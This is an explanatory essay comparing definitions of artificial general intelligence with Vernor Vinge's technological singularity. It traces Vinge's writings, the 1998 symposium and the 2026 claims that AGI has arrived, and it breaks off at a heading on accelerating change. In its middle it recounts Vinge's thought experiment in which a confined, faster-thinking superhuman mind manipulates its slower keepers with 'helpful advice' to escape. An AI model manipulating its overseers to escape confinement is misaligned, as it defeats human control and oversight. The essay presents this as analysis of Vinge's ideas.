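# Whether Artificial General Intelligence Is the Same Thing as Vernor Vinge's Technological Singularity

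## What AGI means, and what "the same as the singularity" could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches human ability across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The technological singularity, in the sense that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made famous in 1993, is a turning point in history when minds smarter than any human come into existence. From then on, progress runs much faster and humans understand much less of it. People still treat the system and the event as the same thing, some of them deliberately.

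Journalists usually slide from one term to the other without calling them synonyms outright. Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?* (2023) opens with Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence, moves on to the companies trying to build AGI, and then applies Vinge's phrase about the end of the human era to a successful AGI. It later separates the two, reporting that some experts regard AGI as the route to the Singularity. A smaller and more common slip is to define AGI as a moment. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘AGI has arrived’* (2026), for example, describes it as "the point at which AI is capable of performing intellectual tasks" at or above the human level. This makes AGI look much like the singularity, which is also a moment.

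The futurist David Wood deliberately equates AGI with the Singularity. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* he introduces the Singularity as "the anticipated creation of Artificial General Intelligence". He explains his reasons most clearly in a later article, Wood (2023), *The Singularity*. An AGI would have as much common sense and general knowledge as any human, and would pursue its goals at least as competently. Whatever goal people gave it, it would probably work out that more resources and better thinking would help it succeed. It would therefore start improving itself and soon become a superintelligence. For readers who doubt that a machine could redesign itself alone, Wood adds that people can stay involved at first, since they already use one generation of AI tools to help design the next.

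A superintelligence is a mind, artificial or not, that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. An AGI might be about as good as a competent accountant, engineer and translator, while a superintelligence would be far better than the best of each. An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines that can design better machines do so, and those machines design still better ones, until they far exceed human intelligence. I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, described this process in 1959.

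Wood may well be right about what an AGI would go on to do. But if AGI would lead to the Singularity, as he argues, then the two are different things. His fuller definition of the Singularity supports this. It has four parts: a radical break in human history; AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans" as the trigger; a change that takes a decade at most once it starts; and outcomes that nobody can practically foresee. Human-level AGI is not in any of the four. The trigger is superintelligence, and Wood calls its emergence only one step in a sequence of changes.

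Writers have also used "singularity" inconsistently, according to AISafety.info, an introductory reference site. Some stress the rate of progress, some the feedback loop of self-improvement, and some the impossibility of knowing what superhuman minds would do. The site adds that AI alignment researchers no longer use the word much. Wood considers the weakest usage to be that of Singularity University, a teaching organisation for which the word means little more than the kind of disruption that digital photography brought to film. He suggests a small "s" for that usage. The convention is handy for distinguishing Vinge's event, the Singularity, from any looser period of very fast technological change, which can be called a singularity.

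### How high the definitions set the bar

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on new technology and international security, but hardly anybody noticed. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that can do the work of a human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Human level is the minimum in this definition, so superhuman systems also count.

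A second group later invented the term independently. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), published by the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, some researchers were planning a book in 2001 and could not agree on a title. They rejected "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" on the mailing list, and the group settled on it in 2002. Around 2005, Gubrud, whom the group did not know, joined an online discussion and said he had used the term years before.

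This group wanted the word to convey breadth, and cared less about how capable the general machine had to be. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that they were reacting to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov and could do nothing else. Legg's later formal work with Marcus Hutter shows the same emphasis. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it by adding up an agent's expected score in every computable environment. Each score is weighted by 2 to the power of minus K, where K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. Humans fall somewhere on this scale, but it has no threshold for human-level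 intelligence.

Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the book, holds the same view. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Goertzel and the other pioneers who brought the term "AGI" into common use fully expected machines to pass that point one day, and they called the later stage artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What Would Count as AGI Really Arriving?"; 吴, 2026) finds three conditions in that definition: the system must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and do it largely on its own. Consciousness, emotion and humanlike thinking are not required. For comparison with the Singularity, the important word is "outperform", because it puts the bar above the human level. How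 far above depends on which humans OpenAI had in mind, and the charter's wording fits either average workers or the best ones. A system that beat the average worker in most jobs could still trail every good specialist, but one that beat the best worker in most jobs would beat the best chip designers, lawyers and AI researchers, and it would be hard to say how it fell short of superintelligence.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with six levels of performance: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. It records separately whether a system is narrow or general. An Emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The paper rated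 ChatGPT as Emerging at the time. As Scientific American points out, it did not specify which tasks to test, how many tasks make a system general, or how to measure the human skill used for comparison.

The ladder's label for a general system on the top step is artificial superintelligence. The ladder therefore runs from a 2023 chatbot to the kind of mind Vinge wrote about, and every step from Emerging to the top is a grade of AGI. On this definition, no one can say whether AGI has arrived without first naming a step.

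*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, returns to a fixed standard, defining AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on more than a century of test results: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the total score, and the tests are adapted from those psychologists give to people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 (2025) scored a little under 60 percent. The models did well on knowledge and mathematics but very badly at storing long-term memories, because they did not keep what they had learned from one session to the next.

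This definition sets AGI at human level, since a score of 100 percent describes an educated adult and the scale goes no higher. It rates abilities rather than job performance, so a system could score 100 percent without anyone having shown that it can run a hospital or a research laboratory. It keeps AGI further from superintelligence than any of the other definitions except the lower steps of DeepMind's ladder.

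Over the years, the term AGI has come to cover a narrower range of tasks but imply a higher level of ability. Early tests of general intelligence involved greasing a car or making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Mitchell notes that when robots kept failing at such tasks, people dropped the physical world from the definition and settled for what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean what he would call ASI, or else mean that the machine is conscious. He thinks they have confused breadth with level of ability, which are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely string sentences together.

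AGI means broad ability at some level, and the higher that level is set, the smaller the gap between AGI and superintelligence. If AGI has to be better than every human, it is superintelligence, and its arrival is what Vinge took to be the start of the Singularity. The two ideas look identical to people who set the level that high. Most of the older definitions set it at human ability, where the term is most useful. That leaves a gap between AGI and superintelligence, and any claim about what happens in that gap needs an argument.

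### Who says AGI already exists

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to judge whether Astra qualifies. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from around the same time, where he called AGI an "almost blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He also said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but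 that it had not happened that way.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. He had also said this in March, according to Fortune (2026), when the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested an unusual measure of AGI, which was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, noted that Huang's September post did not mention that measure, and the post offered no other. OpenAI used Nvidia's chips to train Astra, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial reason to make the claim.

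Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given several answers. In a December 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, published with *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he complained that the term AGI is "very under-defined", a remark that Hiner highlights in *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6*. He proposed that everyone agree AGI had already gone "whooshing by". "It didn't change the world that much," he said, though he allowed that it would in the long term, and then added, "okay, fine, we built AGIs" (Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*). Seven months later he described AGI as still ahead but "very close" and placed GPT-5.6 near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In September he expected Astra to invent new things that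 matter, and told an audience, "That's a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, 2026).

Altman said from the start that the word was badly defined, so it would be unfair to call this a contradiction, but his statements are poor evidence about machines. His proposed definition of superintelligence from the December interview is more informative. He suggested that a system would qualify when it could do a better job as president of the United States, head of a major company or scientist in charge of a very large laboratory than any person could, even a person with AI to help. These are all economically valuable jobs, so his definition of superintelligence differs from the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter mainly in which jobs the system must do and which humans it must outperform.

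Others accept that AGI exists but attach less importance to it. Agüera y Arcas dates it to the first models with a command of language, because people can ask a system that has language to do an open-ended range of things. He and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the same argument in 2023. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, accuses independent critics of stretching the definition towards superintelligence so that nothing can meet it.

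The accusation is partly justified. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten tasks to make the idea of an educated adult's versatility concrete, and they treat success at eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. They also include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. A single system that could do most of these tasks would be more versatile than any one person.

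Still, the sceptics have arguments that do not rest on the list. Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less reading than today's models need. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. "We just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding," the economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg. He had just used GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, which worked but required him to sit with it for three hours.

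Astra's test results are mixed evidence on whether it is AGI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematical problems, but 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to explore unfamiliar environments without instructions and work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The ARC Prize team, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours if a 50 percent success rate is good enough, but only on tasks of 70 minutes if the user needs 80 percent.

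It is also unclear which machine the word "AGI" applies to. Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society points out that abilities spread over several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them.

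There is no generally accepted test for AGI, and neither Brockman nor Huang named one. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the definitions mostly suit the economic interests of whoever is trying to build it. The word did have financial consequences for a time, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had a clause that depended on AGI until the companies replaced it with a fixed term. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities work against each other.

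One can take these objections seriously and still use the term AGI, as long as one states which standard it refers to. If AGI requires only generality, it has existed for years. If it requires the full range of an educated adult's abilities, with an adult's reliability and memory, Astra's record still looked incomplete in September 2026. It was far better than nearly everyone at mathematics, but worse than a decent office worker at some office tasks. Under the charter's standard, the answer depends on how one interprets "most" and "humans".

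### Meaning, sufficiency and necessity

In his remark about AGI whooshing by, Altman said that OpenAI had built AGIs and that the world had not changed much. Many people disagreed with him, but they understood the claim. If "AGI" and "the Singularity" meant the same thing, he would have been contradicting himself by saying that a great break in history had happened and changed little. According to 吴, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will be able to find the bend in the curve afterwards. That forecast could also be wrong, but it too makes sense only if the two terms mean different things.

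AGI and the Singularity would be different things even if AGI always caused the Singularity, so a defender of Wood could not rely on that link to argue that the difference in wording hardly matters. Pulling the plug on a full bath may always empty it, but pulling the plug is an act that takes a second, while the water takes several minutes to drain.

Someone can also empty the bath with a bucket and leave the plug in, and if hair has blocked the drain, pulling the plug won't empty it. Anyone who defines "pulling the plug" as "emptying the bath" can't describe either case. Similarly, defining the Singularity as the creation of AGI assumes the answers to two questions that need evidence: whether the Singularity could happen without AGI, and whether AGI would lead to it.

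"Is AGI the same as the Singularity?" combines three questions, which can have different answers. Do the two terms mean the same thing? Would building AGI be sufficient to bring about the Singularity? Is AGI necessary for the Singularity?

Whether AGI is sufficient for the singularity depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI requires only generality, and Agüera y Arcas is right that early language models had it, then AGI is plainly not sufficient, since people lived alongside those models for years and could still follow what was going on. If AGI must beat every human at everything, the question is nearly trivial, because creating such a system is already the central part of Vinge's event, and the only open question is whether rapid, bewildering change would follow. The case worth arguing about is the one in between, a machine of roughly human ability in all areas. Wood's argument requires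 this machine to improve itself, or help people improve it, until it is far beyond human ability. It also requires this to happen quickly, and the rest of the world, including its factories, laboratories and parliaments, to change at a similar pace. Any one of these steps could fail even if the others held.

Whether AGI is necessary for the Singularity is a separate question, which the slogan "AGI is the Singularity" obscures. Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence, as Wood himself reports in Transpolitica, include close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. If either of those succeeded first, superhuman minds would exist without anyone having built an AGI. Anyone who thinks AGI is necessary has to show that these other routes cannot succeed, or that they are so slow that a machine will always get there first.

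## What Vinge meant by the Singularity

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He recalled the occasion in a 2001 interview with the magazine Locus, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes in its *Singularity* entry. It had struck him that if anyone ever built a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be very different. People would no longer provide the creative impetus, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable".

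In January 1983, Vinge described the idea in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. On his university website, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point nobody could see past. He compared it to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly describing a problem for science-fiction writers, who could set a story more than a century ahead only by putting a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

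Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) made the term popular, according to the philosopher Max More in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*. The characters were in stasis when the Singularity happened, and they come out to a world with no people. Hal Finney (1998) pointed out in a mailing list message that advanced AI does not seem to have caused the novel's Singularity. The character who lived closest to the event describes technology that gave people something like telepathy and produced a group mind.

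### The argument of the 1993 essay

The full argument came ten years after the column, when Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a NASA symposium that the world was on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. The cause would be the creation, through technology, of entities with greater than human intelligence. He listed four ways in which this might happen:

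- Researchers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- The interface between computer and user becomes so intimate that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The variety made Vinge more confident, because the Singularity did not depend on any single field succeeding. He thought AI was probably not the easiest way. He grouped network and interface research under the name intelligence amplification, which means using computers, networks or biology to make people more intelligent. He argued that evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on a human mind ought to be easier than working out what a mind is and then constructing one. He thought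 the internet was progressing fastest and might "run us into the Singularity before anything else".

One of Vinge's examples makes it harder to know when the threshold has been crossed. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. If so, people with computers could already get superhuman scores, yet nobody thought the human era had ended. Vinge must have meant superhuman intelligence to be something well beyond what such tests measure, but he never gave a measure of his own.

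Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence would lead to faster progress, and he supported this with an analogy from evolution. An animal species can adapt to a problem, but usually no faster than natural selection, in which each solution is tried out on living animals. In Vinge's words, "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can instead imagine what would happen if they did something and reject bad ideas without trying them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Vinge thought that a mind running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

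Vinge saw no reason why the new minds would not create still more intelligent ones, on a still shorter time scale. He quoted I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion and said that Good had captured "the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. Vinge argued that such an intelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century.

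Vinge called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality ...". By models he meant how people extrapolate from the present to the future. His example was again science-fiction writers, who extrapolate for a living and increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He said he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the event, and the one he gave was the rise of humankind.

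The rise of humans is only one case, so it is a weak basis for predicting how fast change would come. The comparison gives a reason to expect that a new kind of mind would speed things up, but it doesn't give a rate. Vinge knew this and usually wrote "probably" or "perhaps" when he discussed the pace, though he was much firmer about the cause.

He was also unusually specific about the date. The first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and he expected this trend to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had teased AI enthusiasts for saying the same thing for the previous thirty years, so Vinge also gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. Thirty years from 1993 ended in 2023, and by then nobody had created a superhuman intelligence of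 the kind he described, but his range extends to 2030.

Vinge's dates depended on a guess about the computing power of the human brain. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop held by the company Thinking Machines thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to his own range. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case those computers might be less powerful than the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if this second minority was right, the Singularity might never happen.

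### Why fast progress alone is not enough

Vinge did not claim to be the first to use the word. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, and recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress appeared to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

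Vinge quoted this passage in 1993 but said that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, not of minds greater than human. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he added. He made the same distinction in the Locus interview eight years later. Both men expected a future that people could not know, but von Neumann thought technology would become too advanced, while Vinge's "fundamental reason" was that technology would create something smarter than a human.

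Ulam was paraphrasing one conversation from memory, so nobody can be sure what von Neumann meant, and Vinge reasonably hedged with "appeared". Vinge himself clearly held that an era of extremely fast technical change would not be the Singularity if humans remained the most intelligent beings, however bewildering the change was.

Vinge also doubted that such an era could last. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He had in mind *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), in which the biologist Gunther Stent predicted that progress would end in general comfort. Vinge reasoned that better hardware takes increasingly complicated design work, and that if people could not automate this work, hardware performance would begin to level off early in the 2000s. Some machines would be very powerful, and digital signal processing might be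 impressive, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably regard the period as a golden age, "and it would also be an end of progress."

Vinge noted that on page 137 of the book, Stent himself says the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to break his projections. The two men therefore agreed about what would happen with or without transhuman intelligence, and differed over whether it was likely to be developed.

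Vinge applied the same reasoning to nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of almost anything by arranging molecules. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that nanotechnology without superintelligence would make progress very fast by the standards of the day but would not produce a singularity. Vinge agreed, replying that tools and design problems would become so complex that overall progress would level off, as in Stent's golden age. He had already written stories about this, set in what he called the "Slow Zone". In them, many neat inventions appear, but all technical progress runs out within a few hundred years, and humanity looks back on the present as the "era of failed dreams".

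In Vinge's golden age, machines never become good enough to take over the design work, but AGI with human-level ability could take over much of it. Machines at that level would not be superhuman, so their arrival would not be the Singularity, but they would remove at least part of the obstacle that he expected to stop progress. Vinge did not say how a world with human-level machines and nothing smarter would develop, and his writing does not directly imply either a golden age or a runaway.

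### Where human-level AI comes in

Human-level AI appears briefly in the 1993 essay, in a parenthesis attached to the first of the four routes. Vinge wrote that most controversy about AI was over whether anyone could create "human equivalence in a machine". If the answer was yes, he had little doubt that people could build more intelligent beings shortly afterwards. Human equivalence is roughly what people now call AGI, and Vinge placed it shortly before the Singularity.

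Vinge described the same order of events in a remark that the technology writer Kevin Kelly quoted and Elon University reproduces. He said his vision was "very narrow" compared with other apocalyptic visions. If people ever made machines as smart as humans, he said, it was "only a small leap" to imagine that people would soon make, or cause to be made, machines smarter than any human. He called that "the end of the human era."

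Vinge's brief remarks help explain how the two ideas merged. In the Locus interview, for example, he went straight from human-equivalent intelligence to a very different world and left out the smarter machines in between. If the step from human-equivalent to smarter machines is small, it is natural to use one name for both stages. But that step depends on a claim about what people or machines would do next, and the 1993 parenthesis contains no argument for it. Good's argument cannot support the claim either, because it begins with a machine that can already far surpass every human at every intellectual activity.

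The gap nearly closes in one case. While discussing whether people could safely confine a superhuman machine, Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that led to escape. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge called this kind of superintelligence, a mind of human quality that merely runs faster, "weak superhumanity". He added that such an entity would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own.

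Strong superhumanity means a mind that is better in quality as well as faster. To show the difference, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running far faster than normal. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" he asked. He clearly thought not, though he allowed that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

An AGI that ran fast enough would be weakly superhuman without any improvement in the quality of its thought. A developer might build a machine that thinks as well as a human at human speed, or even more slowly, which Vinge mentioned as a far-fetched possibility if people had to make do with weak computers. Neither machine would be even weakly superhuman. On fast enough chips, the same software would become weakly superhuman without any new discovery about intelligence.

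It is less clear whether that would be enough for the Singularity. In *Singularity* (1998), a message to an online discussion of his ideas, Vinge considered uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. In the most conservative version, an upload is only a faster human. If people had only this version, he wrote, the uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", and even immortality would not take them beyond the original blueprint. To the outside world, however, "a form of superhumanity would exist." A fast AGI of human quality would be in much the same position. It could invent things too quickly for people to keep up, but a human might have thought of each one, and a patient human could presumably understand it eventually.

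Vinge thought the best guesses about life after the Singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. In *Technological Singularity*, a revised text of the essay, Vinge (1993) expected strongly superhuman entities to communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing. Pieces of a self could merge or exist in several copies, and self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Much of what he found strange about the era after the Singularity comes from these possibilities, but a machine could match an educated adult without any of them.

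Human-level machines, which people now call AGI, would have a humble role as components in the era after the Singularity. Vinge wrote that there would still be plenty of niches for "human-equivalent automation", such as controlling devices or running the lower functions of larger minds. Some human equivalents might do nothing but process signals.

### The 1998 symposium

Five years after the essay, the economist Robin Hanson tried to get Vinge's idea examined properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he complained that there had been thousands of conversations about it, but that they ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic for long. He invited 34 people to write comments, and thirteen people contributed. Good, Stent and the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec were invited but did not contribute. Vinge answered each comment, and from September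 6 to 20, 1998, he and the commentators debated with anyone who wanted to take part on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technology. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later published a version of the discussion in the book *The Transhumanist Reader*.

When questioned, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. The first is that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continues for another few years. The second is that its existence would produce forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past."

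Both points are milder than the essay. In 1993 Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence was imminent and that people would have to discard their models. In 1998 he called it plausible and wrote that people would understand less than before. Neither point is about speed. In his message to the list, Vinge added that the points do not specify or restrict the form of the world afterwards, which he was happy to speculate about, usually after admitting that he shouldn't.

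Vinge took "singularity" from mathematics and physics to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) defined it more exactly as a place where "some regularity property is lost". For example, the graph of the absolute value of x has a sharp corner at zero, where it has no slope, although its height there is finite. Several commentators had thought the word meant that some quantity goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Vinge denied meaning this and said that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the name. He even liked "the transcendence" as an alternative, although he worried about its religious associations.

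Bostrom wrote that people used "the singularity" to mean at least three different things, and that even the same person sometimes used it differently on different occasions. He called the three meanings Verticality, the claim that progress becomes extremely fast at some point; Superintelligence, the claim that minds far beyond the human level will come into existence; and Unpredictability, the claim that we cannot know what follows. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which were part of the definition.

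Bostrom imagined a case in which superintelligence arrives and progress becomes extremely fast, but the results turn out to be predictable. One could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called the choice purely verbal and wanted it settled so that people would stop talking past one another.

In a partial reply, Vinge wrote that very fast progress, which Bostrom called Verticality, was "just a plausible side effect" of the creation of superintelligence. He thought it was likely, mostly by analogy with past progress, but he did not make it part of the meaning of the Singularity. If superhuman minds arrived and the world changed slowly, the Singularity would still have happened. Vinge hoped for a slow transition because he thought it would be far safer.

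Vinge was less definite about Unpredictability. Several commentators, including Bostrom, rejected the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Vinge still suspected they would be, but admitted that he had no "killer argument" and settled for a milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind and less knowable than in the past. This milder claim is the second of his two points, so some loss of understanding does seem to be part of his idea. He never said whether Bostrom's test case would count as a Singularity, but his remark that superhumanity is the essence suggests that he would have said it did and admitted he was wrong about the consequences.

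The exchange also touched on human-level AI that leads to nothing greater. Max More found human-level AI fairly plausible and superintelligence much less so. Vinge replied that, in his experience, most people found human-level machines harder to believe in than the step beyond them. He then spent most of his answer on a future in which machines never reach human level. That was reasonable in 1998, but he said little about a capable AGI that stays at human level, which is the case that now matters most.

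### Later statements and the forecast

Vinge kept this definition for the rest of his career. In the talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) said it was plausible that people could fairly soon "create (or become) creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", and that events afterwards are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. The words "or become" keep intelligence amplification in the definition, but they are easily overlooked. The writer Stewart Brand's summary of the talk, *Non-Singularity scenarios*, for example, described a transformation driven by AIs that soar past human capacity with shocking suddenness.

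A database abstract also describes Vinge (2008), *Signs of the singularity*, in terms that cover AGI. It gives the subject of the article, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, as the possibility of machines "equal in intelligence or more intelligent than humans". But the passage that Gizmodo reprinted is about systems as far beyond us as early humans were beyond other animals.

In that passage Vinge defended the possibility of a "hard takeoff", a transition so abrupt that one successful experiment transforms the world within hours. He based it partly on the rise of humans and partly on the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in 2003. The worm is a weak precedent, since copying a program to more computers is far easier than designing a better mind. Vinge's time scales also varied. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of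 the 1993 essay with notes he added in 2003, Vinge (2013) put a hard takeoff at a few hundred hours and a soft one at decades, perhaps more than a century. In the 2005 talk, he put a hard takeoff at perhaps less than 100 hours and a soft one at years. He treated speed as a side effect, so none of this changes what the Singularity is.

His view of the likely route changed more. When he ranked the possibilities on September 15, 1998, he put a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained distribution" first. This meant huge numbers of small networked processors in everyday objects, which he later called Digital Gaia. No Singularity came second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the idea that humanity and its machines together form a single being, which would probably bring a very gentle takeoff. He did not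 name a conventional AI project among the four. By 2010 it was first on his list of paths again, though he did not say the list was ranked.

Vinge did not change his dates. He wrote in 2003 that the range still seemed reasonable, and he later told a conference on applied AI that the Singularity remained "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the relatively near future, on the schedule he gave in 1993 (Vinge, 2010). He died in March 2024. His range runs through the end of 2030, so his forecast has not yet succeeded or failed.

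In the 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that his 1993 essay had missed the strongest argument against the Singularity, which was that people might have enough hardware and still be unable to organise it into anything superhuman. He turned this into a half-joking law, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. It says that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, E, grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, H, or E = k log H, where k is a constant. Each doubling of hardware power then adds the same amount to E, so exponential growth in hardware would yield only linear gains in what software could do. When he first proposed the law in 1998, he called it "a bungle" as stated, because he had given no way to measure effectiveness.

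In the 2007 talk, Vinge described the world that would result. Software projects fail more and more spectacularly, demand for faster hardware disappears because nobody can use it properly, and chipmakers slow down though they have reached no physical limit. Historians come to call the period the Age of Failed Dreams. In 2040, nerds in old people's homes wander about asking where the Singularity is. Vinge thought a golden age like Stent's might follow, but he found it more plausible that civilisation would go through repeated cycles of disaster and recovery.

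At the 1998 symposium, Vinge also named a sign to watch for. If programming stayed a kind of engineering, with deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If people began to get results from very powerful hardware by non-deterministic, biological approaches, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. He was roughly right about the method but somewhat early. The developers of today's leading AI systems train large artificial neural networks, a design loosely inspired by the brain, rather than writing out the systems' behaviour line by line. Their success is good evidence against the failure Vinge feared most, and it has brought machines much closer to human equivalence. He would still have wanted to see a greater-than-human mind before calling it the Singularity.

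## The accelerating-change thesis and how it differs from Vinge's

The accelerating-change thesis is the claim that technological progress as a whole speeds up along a smooth curve, which people can project forward. Its best-known defender is the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word "singularity". Kurzweil starts his argument from this progress, whereas Vinge started from a new kind of mind and thought that very fast progress would probably follow.

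### The law of accelerating returns

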